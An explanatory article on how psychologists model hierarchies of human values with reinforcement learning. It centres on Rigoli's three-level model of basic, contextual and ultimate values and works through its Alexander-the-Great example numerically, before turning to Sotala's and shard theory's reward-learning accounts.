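# The hierarchy of human values and what reward-based learning explains about it

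## Reward, value and the three levels

A hierarchy of values is an ordering of the things a person cares about, from simple pleasures and pains to the principles that guide their life. Psychologists have proposed many such orderings, some with three levels. Basic values, at the bottom, are outcomes that feel good or bad by nature, such as food, pain or other people's approval. Contextual values, in the middle, are things or actions that a person has come to value because they predict basic values in certain situations. Ultimate values, at the top, are abstract rules or goals that a person follows across situations, such as "do not lie". "Ultimate" here means most abstract, not last in time.

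For example, a four-year-old girl gives half her biscuit to another child, and her father praises her. She enjoys the praise without having been taught to, so approval counts as a basic value. Over the next year she finds that sharing toys with two friends pleases them and the adults in the room, while sharing with her older brother mostly means losing the toy. She starts to look forward to sharing with those two friends, which is a contextual value. At thirty she gives money to strangers who will never thank her and stays late to help a colleague she does not much like. If asked why, she says that one ought to be generous. "Be generous" has become an ultimate value, which she now applies even in situations where nobody ever praised her.

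The story is an illustration, and its last step is the least certain. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) asks whether a person could come to want an abstract concept such as "being generous" for its own sake. He sketches how this might happen as the brain generalises from concrete cases, but calls the sketch speculative and untested. The woman may instead still be seeking approval indirectly, or she may have adopted the rule from the people who raised her, with reward playing little part. Much of the debate over these explanations uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and computer programs learn from rewards which states and actions are worth choosing.

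### What "value" means

The word "value" has three meanings in this literature. In a learning algorithm, a value is a number that estimates future reward. In discussions of taste, it is a liking, as when a girl enjoys sharing with her friends. In ethics and survey research, it is a principle that someone lives by.

These are easy to separate. A chess program stores a value for each position it considers, but we needn't suppose that it enjoys any of them. The grown woman may hold to generosity even when she gets no pleasure from it. Wanting and liking can also separate within one person. Rigoli discusses Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, in which people at an advanced stage want the drug intensely but get little pleasure from taking it. Rigoli ties reward to wanting, because wanting drives choice, whereas the usual definition of a basic value relies on pleasure. This difference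 rarely matters for food or praise, since people mostly like what they want, but it does make the terms imprecise.

### Reward functions, value functions and choice

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. In Rigoli's example, a person in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function gives the chocolate 10 and the fridge 0, but the value of opening the fridge is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

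Later rewards usually count for less. The value of a state is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, praise worth 10 that will come two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the value of the current state. The size of a reward can also depend on the body's condition. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, which sets up the same framework, points out that water is worth more to someone who is thirsty.

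The kitchen example also provides a working definition of means and ends. Chocolate is an end because its own entry in the reward function is above zero. Opening the fridge is a means because its entry is zero and the person wants it open only for what is inside. Something can be both, as running is for a person who enjoys it and also does it for their health. The question about the four-year-old is then whether sharing has a positive entry of its own. If its entry is 0 and praise has an entry of 10, she shares as a means to praise. If sharing has acquired a positive entry, it has become an end, and she should keep doing it where she knows no praise will follow. An observer usually couldn't tell the difference, so experimenters use a devaluation test, in which they make the original reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for the conditioned reinforcer, the stimulus that used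 to predict that reward.

Persistence is harder to interpret than this suggests, because there are two ways of choosing, which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes in computational terms. A model-free learner estimates the average reward of each action from experience, stores the results in something like a look-up table, and tends to pick whatever scores well. A model-based learner builds a causal model of the world, including how good each outcome is, and uses it to work out a plan. Using the table takes little computation, but a stored value doesn't change until the learner experiences the new consequences. Planning takes far more computation but adapts at once. In an example from *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, somebody who stops at the same coffee shop every morning on the way to work is probably choosing in the model-free way.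 When the shop is shut for maintenance, the same person has to think, and makes coffee at home.

Suppose the girl's father stops praising her for sharing. If she plans, and knows that the praise has ended, she may stop sharing immediately. If she relies on stored values, she will keep sharing for a while, and an onlooker could easily think she is acting on principle rather than out of habit.

### Learning from prediction errors

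Stored values have to come from somewhere. The best-known account of how they form is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals:

V(t+1) = V(t) + a(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value of a cue on trial t, R(t) is the reward on that trial, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In this example, the cue is a chance to share, the praise that follows is worth 10, a is 0.2, and the child starts out expecting nothing.

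| Trial | Expected before, V(t) | Prediction error, 10 − V(t) | Expected after, V(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5.90 |

Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after n trials the value is 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). It passes 9 on the eleventh trial and never reaches 10. If the praise stops after trial 4, R drops to 0, the error turns negative, and the value falls to 4.72 on the next trial and keeps falling.

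The rule became famous for making learning depend on surprise. Leon Kamin had shown that once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue added alongside the first, even though the second cue now comes just before the outcome every time. Psychologists call this blocking, and it shows that closeness in time is not enough for learning. On the Rescorla-Wagner account, the second cue gains no value because the outcome is already expected, so the error is zero. But the rule works trial by trial and cannot represent when events happen within a trial.

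Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, makes the same kind of correction from moment to moment. It compares each estimate of future reward with the next one, so that the error gradually moves back from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the midbrain dopamine neurons recorded in macaques behaved much like this error, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts. These neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for reward, fired at their usual rate at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

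Later experiments have replicated that finding many times, but have also found much that it does not cover. Dudhabhate and Costa list evidence that dopamine takes part in learning where there is no reward, which a signal about reward alone could not explain. Studies of human behaviour also challenge the simple rule. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants and found that a fast process based on working memory, together with a slower one resembling habit, explained their learning best. Neither was a standard reinforcement learning process. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumption that a handful of slowly updated numbers can sum up a person's history of reward. Researchers still build on the rule.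 *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* starts from it, then adds terms for forgetting, for repeating earlier choices and for habit. The four-trial table shows what learning from reward would look like, but how much of a child's learning works that way remains an open question.

### Three senses of "hierarchy"

The best-known hierarchy ranks human needs by priority, which Maslow (1943) called prepotency in *A Theory of Human Motivation*. Physiological needs come first, then safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualization, the need to become what one is fitted to be. A person who lacks everything wants food most, and as food becomes secure the next need emerges. Maslow thought that several needs could be partly met at once. He illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who is 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 in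 safety, 50 in love, 40 in esteem and 10 in self-actualization. He also listed exceptions to the order, and thought the most important might be people who give up everything for an ideal. He argued that people whose needs were well met in their early years can bear deprivation later, which may help explain how martyrs hold out but explains little about where their ideals came from.

Maslow's list orders needs by priority, not by abstraction. Hunger comes before esteem, but eating is not a specific case of esteem. Most of the list would fit in the bottom level of the three-level model, where Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, puts protection, bonding and social esteem alongside food and drink.

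Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values also has levels, which group narrower values into broader ones. Schwartz defines values as broad goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, and researchers can divide the circle as finely as they like. They usually divide it into ten values, or into 19 narrower ones nested inside the ten, and either set can be gathered into four broad groups. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, used answers from about 3,000 people in eight countries, who read one-line portraits such as "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him" and rated how like them the person was. In an earlier, strict test on the same data, only ten of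 the 19 values were measured alike enough to compare national averages. All 19 passed a looser test that tolerates small differences between countries.

This is decent evidence that people in those eight countries divide up their principles in similar ways, but not evidence of how they acquired them. The broad groups are categories of narrow values, as "fruit" is a category that includes apples, and people do not pursue humility in order to reach the category that contains it. The labels can also mislead. Schwartz calls these "basic human values", but most of them are principles, which would count as ultimate values in the three-level vocabulary. Maslow uses "ultimate" and "basic" almost as synonyms.

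Abstraction, the remaining sense, entered psychology largely through control theory. In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) begin with a thermostat, which compares the current temperature p with a setting r and acts to reduce the difference, e = r − p. In their theory, a person contains many such loops stacked in layers. Higher loops act by choosing the settings of the loops below, and only the lowest loops move muscles. Their example is a man with his finger on a button beside a door. He is ringing the bell (what) by pressing the button (how), perhaps because he wants Aunt Mary to open the door or because he is canvassing for an election (why). They tentatively propose eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and then whole systems of principles, such as a religion or a sense of self.

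Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed the same idea, and one version of their theory has three levels, which can be labelled "how", "what" and "why". *Rebranding exercise* applies this version to walking for half an hour five days a week (how) to lose weight (what) in order to live longer (why). Watkins (2011), in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, gives an example closer to ethics, in which being an honest person is the principle and telling a friend the truth is what it requires in a particular situation.

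Basic, contextual and ultimate values form a hierarchy in this sense, and Rigoli cites Powers and Carver and Scheier as forerunners. But his model differs from control theory in a way that much of the dispute depends on. In control theory, the lowest level is a movement, and each level serves the one above, as when someone walks in order to live longer. In Rigoli's model, the lowest level is a pleasure or a pain, and a person first adopts the rule at the highest level because it tends to bring pleasures about, as when a girl is generous because it wins her affection.

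The two traditions also mean different things by "error". A prediction error is the difference between what a person got and what they expected. The error in a control loop is the difference between what they perceive and what they want, and it can be large even when nothing surprising has happened. Powers and colleagues think this is a strong reason not to explain behaviour by reward. They cite experiments in which rats earned all their food by pressing a lever. As the number of presses needed for a gram of food rose from 20 to 1,000, the rats pressed more and kept their intake at 20 to 25 grams a day. Powers and colleagues argue that if reward strengthens behaviour, the rats should have pressed less as each press earned less food. The argument works against the simplest form of reinforcement theory, but it is much weaker against a learner whose reward function makes food worth more as hunger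 grows, because that learner would press more too.

### The rival accounts

Theorists disagree about where people's abstract values come from. In Rigoli's three-level model, the brain infers them by working out which rule would bring about basic values across the widest range of situations. Another view is that rewards build up a person's values piece by piece over a lifetime. In cultural accounts, values come from the society a person grows up in, and reward plays at most a supporting part in passing them on. In goal-based accounts, the goal comes first, and an outcome is rewarding because it brings that goal closer.

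## The three-level model of basic, contextual and ultimate values

Rigoli, a psychologist at City, University of London, set out the three-level model in *The psychology of ultimate values*, which appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022. Control theorists had already described how abstract goals govern concrete ones, but Rigoli thought they had not explained why a person adopts one abstract goal rather than another. He proposes that the brain adopts whichever rule it expects to bring more basic rewards across situations than any other, and that the person then follows the rule for its own sake, even in situations where it doesn't bring those rewards.

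The closest precedent Rigoli discusses is identity theory, a sociological account of why people act on some of their identities more than others. A man who works through the weekend instead of seeing his children is acting as an employee when he could have acted as a father. Identity theorists attribute this to commitment, which grows with the money and social ties that an identity brings. Rigoli also explains such choices by their benefits, but he aims for a theory of values in general, which would cover both identities such as "be a good father" and values that are not identities, such as "make your child rich".

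His basic values go beyond self-interest, since seeing someone else in pain counts as one. He thinks they are largely innate, stable and common to the whole species, though people vary somewhat. He models contextual values on the conditioned reinforcer, but puts more weight on context. For example, a token that an experimenter has paired with food predicts food only in some places, such as inside the experimental chamber.

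An ultimate value has no such restriction. This distinguishes it from what the behaviourist B. F. Skinner called a generalised reinforcer, such as a token paired with both food and water. The token predicts several kinds of reward, perhaps all in one place, whereas an ultimate value may bring only one kind, such as admiration, but in many places. Rigoli writes ultimate values as commands. His examples include lofty ones ("follow God's commandments"), prohibitions ("do not take drugs") and ordinary goals ("get a PhD", "have two children").

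### Alexander's three possible lives

The worked example starts from an anecdote in Plutarch. Alexander the Great meets Diogenes, a philosopher who has chosen to live in poverty, and remarks that if he were not Alexander he would be Diogenes. Rigoli imagines the king weighing up three lives: conquest, philosophy, and luxury at the Macedonian court. He represents the king's beliefs as a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables together with probabilities for how they depend on one another:

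P(UV, C, CV, BV) = P(UV) × P(C) × P(CV | UV, C) × P(BV | CV, C)

UV is the ultimate value, here conquest, philosophy or luxury. P(UV) is its prior probability, or how attractive each life seems before the king considers reward. C is the context, here the battlefield, the palace or the agora (the public square of a Greek city), and P(C) is how often he expects to be in each. CV is the contextual value, the thing to do or seek. The bar means "given", so P(CV | UV, C) is the probability of a contextual value given an ultimate value and a context. In the example, each combination of ultimate value and context has exactly one contextual value, though the model would allow several. BV is the basic value, which Rigoli reduces to two possibilities, reward and punishment.

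Nothing in the equation links UV to BV directly. Conquest can bring reward only through the actions it requires, so it starts out purely as a means. Rigoli made up the following probabilities of reward for the actions that each life requires.

| Context | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | charge the enemy, 0.9 | flee, 0.2 | flee, 0.2 |
| Palace | motivate the nobles, 0.4 | talk to philosophers, 0.4 | drink, 0.6 |
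| Agora | parade, 0.9 | talk to philosophers, 0.5 | court women, 0.3 |

Charging scores high because other soldiers admire it, and fleeing scores low because it brings shame. The same action can have different values in different places. Talking to philosophers has a 0.5 chance of reward in the agora, 0.4 in the palace and none on the battlefield.

### Choosing an ultimate value

To choose among the three lives, the king reasons backwards. He assumes that reward has come, and asks which rule he was most likely following. Rigoli takes this device from Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, who applied it to choosing a course of action. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* sets out their formula, the probability of a policy given reward is proportional to the probability of reward under that policy, multiplied by the policy's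 prior. Rigoli puts ultimate values in the place of policies:

P(UV | reward) ∝ P(UV) × P(reward | UV)

The last term is an average over contexts. Rigoli does not say how much time Alexander expects to spend in each place, so this example assumes a third in each. The probability of reward is then (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.73 for conquest, (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.37 for philosophy and (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.37 for luxury. If the three lives also have equal priors, the probabilities given reward are 0.50 for conquest, 0.25 for philosophy and 0.25 for luxury.

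Rigoli reports 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and does not state his priors. They cannot have been equal, because conquest is at most four and a half times as rewarding as philosophy in any of the three places, so no mixture of places could produce odds of seven to one from equal priors. With equal time in each place, priors of about 0.54, 0.15 and 0.31 would give his figures. Conquest comes out highest with either these priors or equal ones, and Alexander then pursues it everywhere. In the palace he tries to win over the nobles, although drinking would be more rewarding.

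The prior matters more than the example suggests. Suppose the young Alexander had grown up so devoted to his teachers that philosophy had a prior of 0.6, and conquest and luxury had 0.2 each. The same calculation gives philosophy 0.50, conquest 0.33 and luxury 0.17. He would choose philosophy even though he expects conquest to bring twice as much reward. Rigoli does not explain where priors come from. If upbringing sets them, then culture can outweigh reward in his equations, and the model relies less on reward than it appears to.

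The equations also do not turn the means into an end. Suppose the soldiers and the crowds tire of Alexander, so that charging and parading each fall from 0.9 to 0.3. If he repeats the calculation with equal priors, conquest drops to 0.31 while philosophy and luxury rise to 0.34 each, so he should give up conquering. Rigoli holds that he would carry on because he now wants conquest for its own sake. This is an extra assumption about what happens after the calculation, which Rigoli supports with research showing that animals come to work for things that predict reward. He thinks that people may revise their ultimate values mainly in childhood, in adolescence and in periods of uncertainty, but he gives no rule for when the calculation runs again. Without such a rule, it is hard to say whether Alexander's persistence after a given time counts for or against the theory.

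### Vigour and mood

Rigoli draws two further quantities from the network and gives each a psychological meaning. One is the entropy of the probabilities over ultimate values, a standard measure of uncertainty:

E = −Σ P(UV | reward) × log P(UV | reward)

Entropy is zero when one life has all the probability and highest when all are equally probable, reaching 1.58 for three options in base-2 logarithms. For Alexander, it is 1.16 with Rigoli's published figures and 1.50 with the equal-prior figures. Rigoli suggests that low entropy makes people pursue their ultimate value with vigour, and that high entropy makes them half-hearted because their chosen value is not much better than those they rejected.

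The other quantity is P(reward | UV*), where UV* is the ultimate value the person has chosen. It measures how much reward the chosen life brings, without comparing it to anything, and Rigoli interprets it as mood. For Alexander it is 0.73, as calculated earlier.

Vigour can be high while mood is low, because vigour depends on how the alternatives compare and mood does not. If every probability in Alexander's table were halved, conquest would still have 0.50 against 0.25 and 0.25. He would campaign just as hard, but his mood would fall from 0.73 to 0.37. Rigoli's own example is a believer who thinks the purpose of life is to suffer for one's sins. The believer is miserable, but expects a life of pleasure to lead to hell and other people's contempt, so the choice is clear and the believer pursues penance with energy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that penance brings reward with probability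 0.2 and pleasure with probability 0.02. With equal priors, penance is favoured ten to one, but mood is only 0.2. Rigoli also suggests that depression may combine high entropy with low expected reward, so that a person neither knows what to live for nor gets much from what they do.

This neatly separates drive from happiness, but both readings are suggestions, and the little related evidence is indirect. Rigoli (2022), in *Political Extremism and a Generalized Propensity to Discriminate Among Values*, assumed that the importance a person gives to a value equals their inclination towards it multiplied by β, a number that is the same for all of that person's values. People with a high β rate their values far apart, and people with a low β rate them as about equally important. He predicted that people with extreme political views, on the left or the right, would have a higher β. In four studies,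 the first with 300 British adults and another with representative samples from 29 European countries, more extreme views went with a wider spread of ratings, even after accounting for the broad groups of values. People evidently differ in how sharply they rank their values, as the entropy idea requires. But β is a general trait of the person, while entropy in the three-level model comes from expected reward, and the four studies measured ratings and ideology, not how hard people worked for what they valued.

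This reading of mood fits poorly with some of Rigoli's earlier work. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* (Rigoli, Friston and colleagues, 2016) defines the value of a reward as the difference between the reward and what the person expected in that context, scaled up or down according to how uncertain each of them is. A small reward can then feel like a loss where people expect large ones. If mood worked the same way, a king long used to being rewarded 73 per cent of the time would get little pleasure from it, and his mood would depend on whether things were going better or worse than usual. The model has some experimental support. When participants chose between a sure sum of money and a gamble with the same average payoff, their choices varied with the spread of possible amounts in that block of trials, as the model predicted.

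### Temptation

People with firm principles still give in to things they would rather resist. Rigoli calls these things mundane values and gives the example of someone who lives for their family but is overwhelmed by craving when they see alcohol. He thinks an ultimate value is what a person would pursue with no cue present, whereas a mundane value takes over when a cue brings one particular context to mind.

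To capture this, he adds a variable, CC, for the sights and sounds that go with each context, so the equation gains a term P(CC | C). When Alexander meets a cue, he now gives more weight to the contexts in which it is common, instead of averaging over his whole life. In the version with strong cues, palace sights have a probability of 0.9 in the palace and 0.2 in each of the other two places. If he spends equal time in each place, seeing those sights gives the palace 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 69 per cent of the weight.

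Rigoli says that Alexander now switches to luxury. His numbers do not give that result. With equal priors, the three lives score as follows once the cue is present:

- Conquest: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Philosophy: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50
- Luxury: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64

Dividing each by their sum, 1.86, gives 0.39, 0.27 and 0.34. Luxury gains a good deal, but conquest still wins.

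| Situation, with equal priors | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Palace cue | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Palace cue, drinking raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

No choice of priors yields both of Rigoli's results in the published example. For Alexander to start at 0.7 for conquest and 0.2 for luxury and end up preferring luxury, the cue would have to multiply the odds of luxury against conquest by more than 3.5. With these probabilities of reward, it can multiply them by at most 1.9, whatever the priors on the three lives and however he divides his time among the three places.

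With equal priors, small changes to the numbers do produce a reversal. It is enough to raise the reward for drinking in the palace from 0.6 to 0.8, or to strengthen the cue so that the palace makes up more than about 76 per cent of what Alexander considers. Neither change works with the priors that give starting figures of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, at least with equal time in each place. If the reward for drinking is 0.8 and the priors are readjusted to give those starting figures, conquest still has 0.57 after the cue. In the original example, even complete certainty about being in the palace would not produce a reversal. The illustration is mistaken, but the mechanism can work if the tempting act is rewarding enough, the cue strong enough and the original commitment weak enough. Rigoli's text makes a reversal look easier than that.

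Even when the cue does not change the king's choice, it might weaken his effort. The probabilities 0.39, 0.27 and 0.34 have an entropy of 1.57, almost the maximum. On Rigoli's interpretation of entropy, the king would keep courting the nobles, but half-heartedly. Rigoli does not draw this conclusion himself, though it resembles many people's experience of temptation better than a complete switch from one purpose to another.

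A harder problem is that giving in is not a mistake in this network. The cue directs Alexander's attention to the palace, where drinking does have the best chance of reward, but it doesn't make drinking more pleasant. The more accurately he knows where he is, the more reason he has to drink. In ordinary cases of temptation, tonight's pleasure does harm tomorrow, and the network has no way to carry the effects of one evening into the next day's battle. Rigoli could include the later harm when setting the 0.6, but then drinking would be a good choice rather than a temptation.

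Rigoli applies the same mechanism to conflicts between moral principles. In a common type of experiment, people decide whether they would kill one person to save a group, and more of them agree to kill when the group is larger. He treats the number of lives as the context. If most of the cases a person can imagine involve too few lives to justify a killing, the person follows "do not kill" when nobody mentions a number. A cue that very many lives are at stake then shifts the choice to "save as many lives as possible". The experiments are compatible with this account, but they would produce the same results if people weighed the wrong of killing against the number saved, without any hierarchy.

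### What a rule saves and what it costs

It is not obvious why a brain would evolve to follow rules if doing so sometimes means choosing the less rewarding action. Rigoli speculates that rules save effort, since choosing well in every situation takes a vast amount of information. Someone who holds to "do not lie" need not work out each time whether a lie would bring more reward. If the rule is right most of the time, he argues, the effort it saves outweighs the occasional loss.

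In his own example, conquest everywhere earns reward with probability 0.73, while picking the best act in each place (charging, drinking and parading) would earn it with probability (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80. The rule therefore loses Alexander about 0.07 per choice, on a scale where a certain reward is 1. The rule is worth having if judging each situation on its merits would lose him more than that in time, effort and mistakes.

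The loss from following a single rule depends on how he divides his time. If he spends half of it in the palace and the rest equally on the battlefield and in the agora, the loss rises to 0.10. At 76 per cent in the palace it reaches 0.15, more than twice the original figure. Above that, luxury becomes the better rule and the loss shrinks again. The loss is smallest for people who are mostly rewarded for one kind of conduct, and largest for people who move between settings that reward opposite kinds.

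Ignoring the context also saves less work than the phrase implies. Alexander no longer has to work out whether conquest is worth pursuing where he is, but he still has to know where he is, because conquest means charging in one place and parading in another. Choosing the rule required averaging over every context in the table, so it saves work overall only if he then uses it many times without reconsidering it. The cue mechanism reduces that saving, since he chooses an ultimate value again whenever a strong cue appears.

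Rare disasters are another difficulty. Because Rigoli allows only two outcomes, reward or punishment, a context that comes up once in a hundred choices can never lower the average reward by more than 0.01, however terrible it is. In life, one situation in which honesty gets a friend killed may outweigh years of convenience. The case for a rule is strongest when the stakes are small and similar across situations, but moral rules often apply when the stakes are large and varied.

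In Rigoli's second version of the argument, the brain handles evaluation (what to pursue) separately from planning (how to get it), which statisticians call factorisation. This is sound only if ultimate values stay good across contexts and regardless of the plan a person uses to reach them. Rigoli says that both conditions arguably hold in the real world but gives no evidence, and in his own table the first condition fails in the palace.

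The division between ends and means comes from *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018), which uses dessert as an example. Whether a person takes the cake from a trolley or asks a waiter depends on whether they are at home or in a restaurant. Whether they want it depends on whether they are hungry and whether they are on a diet. These questions are largely independent, so it is efficient to answer them separately. In that theory, though, context affects what a person wants at every level. The belief "I'm on a diet" can overrule hunger, and the fact that today is their birthday can overrule the diet. The highest level is the most sensitive to context, whereas in the three-level model it is the least sensitive. The paper therefore supports separating ends from means, but it doesn't support ignoring context when deciding what to want.

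Experiments on shorter tasks suggest that people take such shortcuts selectively. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* analysed the choices of 89 people in blocks of 15 trials. They could pursue one goal, or pursue two for a larger reward but risk reaching neither. Far from the end of a block, where planning was most complex, a standing preference for one strategy was key to explaining their choices. Planning played a larger part as the end approached. Overall, they performed nearly as well as possible. These results fit the idea that a fixed preference is useful when the calculation is too hard, but fit less well with a rule that persists after the calculation has become easy.

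### Culture, Weber and Marx

The model leads Rigoli to a middle position on culture. Basic values are much the same everywhere, but which rules bring them about depends on the physical environment, technology and the structure of society. In a long peace, a prince with Alexander's tastes might spend 80 per cent of his time in the palace and 10 per cent in each of the other places. By the same table, conquest would then have a 0.50 chance of reward, philosophy 0.39 and luxury 0.53. With equal priors, he would live for luxury, even though his basic values are the same as Alexander's. Rigoli predicts that people who grow up under similar conditions will arrive at similar ultimate values.

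Other people's approval and contempt are themselves basic values, so people tend to adopt rules that earn approval. Other people also supply many of a person's beliefs about what leads to what, and Rigoli expects those beliefs to reflect the ideas of powerful groups in particular. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because even a value that brings no reward can be explained by supposing that people were taught to expect one. A fair test would have to measure what people expect from a rule separately from how much they value it.

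Rigoli uses the model to combine two classic views of where a society's ethics come from and what they do. Max Weber thought that ethical values shape society. He argued that Protestants came to see wealth as a sign of God's favour, and that this belief helped to bring about capitalism. Karl Marx and his followers held that a ruling class acts from economic self-interest and develops moral ideas that justify exploiting everyone else, so the ideas have little force of their own. Rigoli agrees with Marx that ethical values grow out of something more basic and that people are usually unaware of this, although the model's basic values include concern for others as well as economic interest. He agrees with Weber that ethical values, once formed, can influence what people do. A wealthy merchant may come to believe in free trade because it serves merchants, sincerely think it just, and then hold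 to it when it ruins him, and Rigoli says some people might even die for it.

He takes such sacrifices as support for his theory, since they show that people can keep a value after it stops being useful. But they fit equally well with theories in which reward had no part in creating the value. His account differs from these in claiming that the merchant would not have adopted free trade had it not once seemed the most rewarding rule available, and cases of sacrifice are not evidence for or against that claim.

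Rigoli applies the same reasoning to modern life. When technology and social structure keep changing, so do the rules that bring reward, and a peasant needs different rules from an IT technician. He concludes that ultimate values vary more in modern societies, both over time and between people, and that individuals are less certain of them. He describes this as higher entropy and offers it as an explanation of the "crisis of values" that many writers have associated with modernity. He does not measure entropy in any society, so his explanation restates the crisis in the model's terms more than it confirms it.

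He also disputes Max Horkheimer's claim that modern people have stopped asking what is truly right and ask only how to get what they want. Rigoli thinks people have always chosen ultimate values as means to basic ones, and he doubts that military might or religious zeal was any closer to humanity's real ends than scientific progress or getting rich. This answers Horkheimer only if humanity's real ends are the basic values. But Horkheimer was talking about what is truly right or wrong, which a theory of what people find rewarding cannot settle. Rigoli accepts that people can invent better ultimate values than the ones around them. He suggests that in rich countries the pursuit of money may already bring fewer basic rewards than friendship or a more spiritual life would.

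### What the model leaves out

Rigoli acknowledges several limits, the largest being that he does not model how anyone learns the network. A person would have to discover which rules are worth considering, which situations life contains, what each rule requires in each situation, and how often each act is rewarded. The theory applies only once the person knows all of this. Most of what is puzzling about how a child comes to value generosity happens earlier, when she forms the idea of generosity. Rigoli addressed that step only later, in a proposal about generalising from concrete cases. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) describe how social conditions might teach people values. For example, a medieval French serf whose lord punishes disobedience comes to value obedience. Imitation of other people then slows any change when conditions shift. Their framework describes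 causes and effects but has no equations that would supply the missing probabilities.

He also admits that reducing all experience to reward or punishment is a simplification. It makes hunger, grief and public shame interchangeable, and a mild pleasure equivalent to a great one. A life with plenty of food and no friends can score the same as one with plenty of friends and no food. The model also omits planning, which he assumes runs separately and leaves for others to add.

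He also assumes that one ultimate value takes over completely, whereas most people try to be honest, look after their families and succeed at work all at once. He suggests instead that every candidate value might influence behaviour in proportion to its probability. Suppose Alexander therefore follows conquest half the time and each of the other two values a quarter of the time. His chance of reward in the palace rises from 0.40 to 0.45, because he sometimes drinks, but his chance over all three places falls from 0.73 to 0.55, because he sometimes flees from battle. Following several values thus lowers his overall chance of reward in this example. If people follow several anyway, the efficiency of following rules cannot fully explain why they have ultimate values.

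Rigoli proposed the model without fitting it to data, and his only worked example, about a king, uses invented probabilities. The model assumes that something that brings reward in many contexts becomes more valuable than something that brings it in only one, which could be tested fairly directly. For example, a person who has spent money in several towns' markets should value it more than someone who has spent it in only one. Rigoli wrote in 2026 that some circumstantial evidence fits this assumption but that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

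## The view that values are formed by reward over a lifetime

Rigoli's calculation assumes that a person already knows which rules are available and how much reward each brings. Defenders of a rival view start earlier, with a brain that knows very little and learns from reward. They think this learning is enough to explain all of a person's values, including the abstract ones. A child who gets praise for sharing, laughter for jokes and sweetness from juice ends up with many separate likings, some narrow and some broad, and the brain never has to pick one rule to govern the rest.

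Kaj Sotala published one version of this view in 2016. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published another, called shard theory, in 2022. All three were working on how to give AI systems human values, and they drew on existing psychology and machine learning instead of running new experiments on people.

### Sotala's definition

In economics, a person prefers A to B if they would choose A over B. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that this notion of preference cannot define human values because it ignores everything that happens inside the person who chooses.

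One problem with inferring people's values from their choices is inner conflict. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Choices also don't distinguish wanting something from liking it, and Sotala thinks things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want.

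Sotala's other two objections are that a list of preferences doesn't show how a person's values might develop, or how they would apply to something new. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every flight a trespass on each property it crossed, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Someone who knew that landowners preferred to control the air without limit, but not why, could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

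Sotala proposes instead that values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. Suppose that an action in situation s₁ brings a reward, and that situations s₂ to s₅ each lead to s₁. It is useful for a learner to group s₂ to s₅ under one concept, since they are all worth about the same. Sotala's evidence is a program from the company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar value, even when they looked different. This shows that learning from reward can produce such groupings, though a game score is much simpler than the rewards a child receives.

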